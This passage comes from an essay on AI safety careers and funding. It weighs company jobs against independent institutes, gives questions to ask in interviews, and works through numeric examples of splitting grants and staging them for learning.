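| Outside institute | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The institute looks better mainly because somebody else would do 70% of her work at the company. But suppose she would use the company job to study how its agents might secretly cooperate, and no other applicant would. Her displacement there might then be only 0.4, and the company job would score 0.20. So she should consider the actual work she would do in each job more than which kind of employer is better in general.

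In interviews at an AI company, a job candidate can ask who decides which problems she would work on and whether a manager could move her to a product team before the next release. She can also ask whether she may publish a result that makes the company look bad, and what happened to the last safety proposal that would have delayed a model. An institute that tests models should be able to tell her which developers have changed something because of its tests, how it gets access to their models and who funds it.

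Redwood's independence was useful after the Hugging Face breach because the public had more reason to believe Redwood than to believe OpenAI's own staff. Berger says that Redwood and similar groups would clearly not exist without charitable money, and that regulators might later hire people from them. He is not neutral, since his organisation funds Redwood, but experience of investigating several companies would be valuable to a regulator.

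Employees can also influence their company, for example by objecting to a release or threatening to leave, but only if they are willing to. A researcher who joins a company to influence it could write down beforehand what would make her resign, because deciding may be harder once she has friends and unsold shares there.

Companies usually pay more, and Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, but taking a higher salary to donate much of it made more sense when AI safety had little money. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom are about to become millionaires, so one more donor will add less than before. If good researchers are now scarcer than money, a researcher should mostly choose the job where her work does the most good.

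Personal fit can outweigh all of these considerations. Someone who does excellent work on a large team at a company may be miserable and unproductive at an institute with six staff. If she would be three times as likely to succeed at the company, that could easily make up for higher displacement there.

### When to spread bets

Uncertainty about which project is best is, by itself, a poor reason for the donor to give each one a share of the $10 million. If every extra dollar did as much good as the one before, she would do the most expected good by giving everything to the project with the highest score, even if she was only slightly confident that it was best.

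Diminishing returns are a better reason to split the money. Suppose the first $5 million for verification would achieve 2.0 of the project's total value of 2.70, and the second $5 million only 0.7, while the first $5 million for the theory would achieve 1.5 of its 2.28. If the donor splits her money equally, she gets 3.5, which is more than she would get by funding either project alone.

But some projects achieve nothing below a certain size. If the theory needs a team of five for several years, half a grant might not be enough to finish it. The equal split would then be worth only 2.0, and she should give verification the whole $10 million. She can find out which case applies by asking each team what it would do with half the money.

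Spreading bets can also help her learn. Suppose $1 million would pay for the theory's first year, and the results would show whether it was worth continuing. There is a one in four chance that the team makes good progress, which would raise its chance of eventual success to 20%. Otherwise the chance falls to zero. (The average is still 5%, as before.) The donor can then put the remaining $9 million into whichever project looks better:

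- If the first year goes well, the theory is worth 0.2 × 60 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 9.12.
- If it goes badly, $9 million of verification is worth about 2.43, assuming that its value is proportional to its funding.

On average this plan is worth 0.25 × 9.12 + 0.75 × 2.43, or about 4.10. That is about 50% more than she would get by giving the whole $10 million to verification immediately, even though the theory looked slightly worse at the start. The plan is worth more because she can stop paying if the first year goes badly.

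The example assumes that one year is long enough to judge whether a project is promising, which may be false for a theory that needs eight. The verification team also loses a year while it waits, and some good mathematicians will refuse a job with only a year's guaranteed pay. Still, for every risky project, the donor should ask what she could learn from a smaller first grant, and agree with the applicants beforehand on what would make her stop funding it.

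A project's value may also depend on when dangerous systems arrive. Monitoring tools are most useful if that happens within two years, whereas theoretical work helps more if it takes fifteen. One donor doesn't have to cover every possibility, because other people also fund the field. If most of them are preparing for rapid progress, she can do more good by funding work that would matter if progress is slow, provided that slow progress is reasonably likely.

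A researcher can divide her effort much less. Working part-time on four problems would leave her a beginner in all of them, and other people can pursue the options she gives up. But she can test a choice before she commits by doing a three-month project with each of two teams. That would take a tenth of her five years and could save her from spending the rest on work that doesn't suit her.
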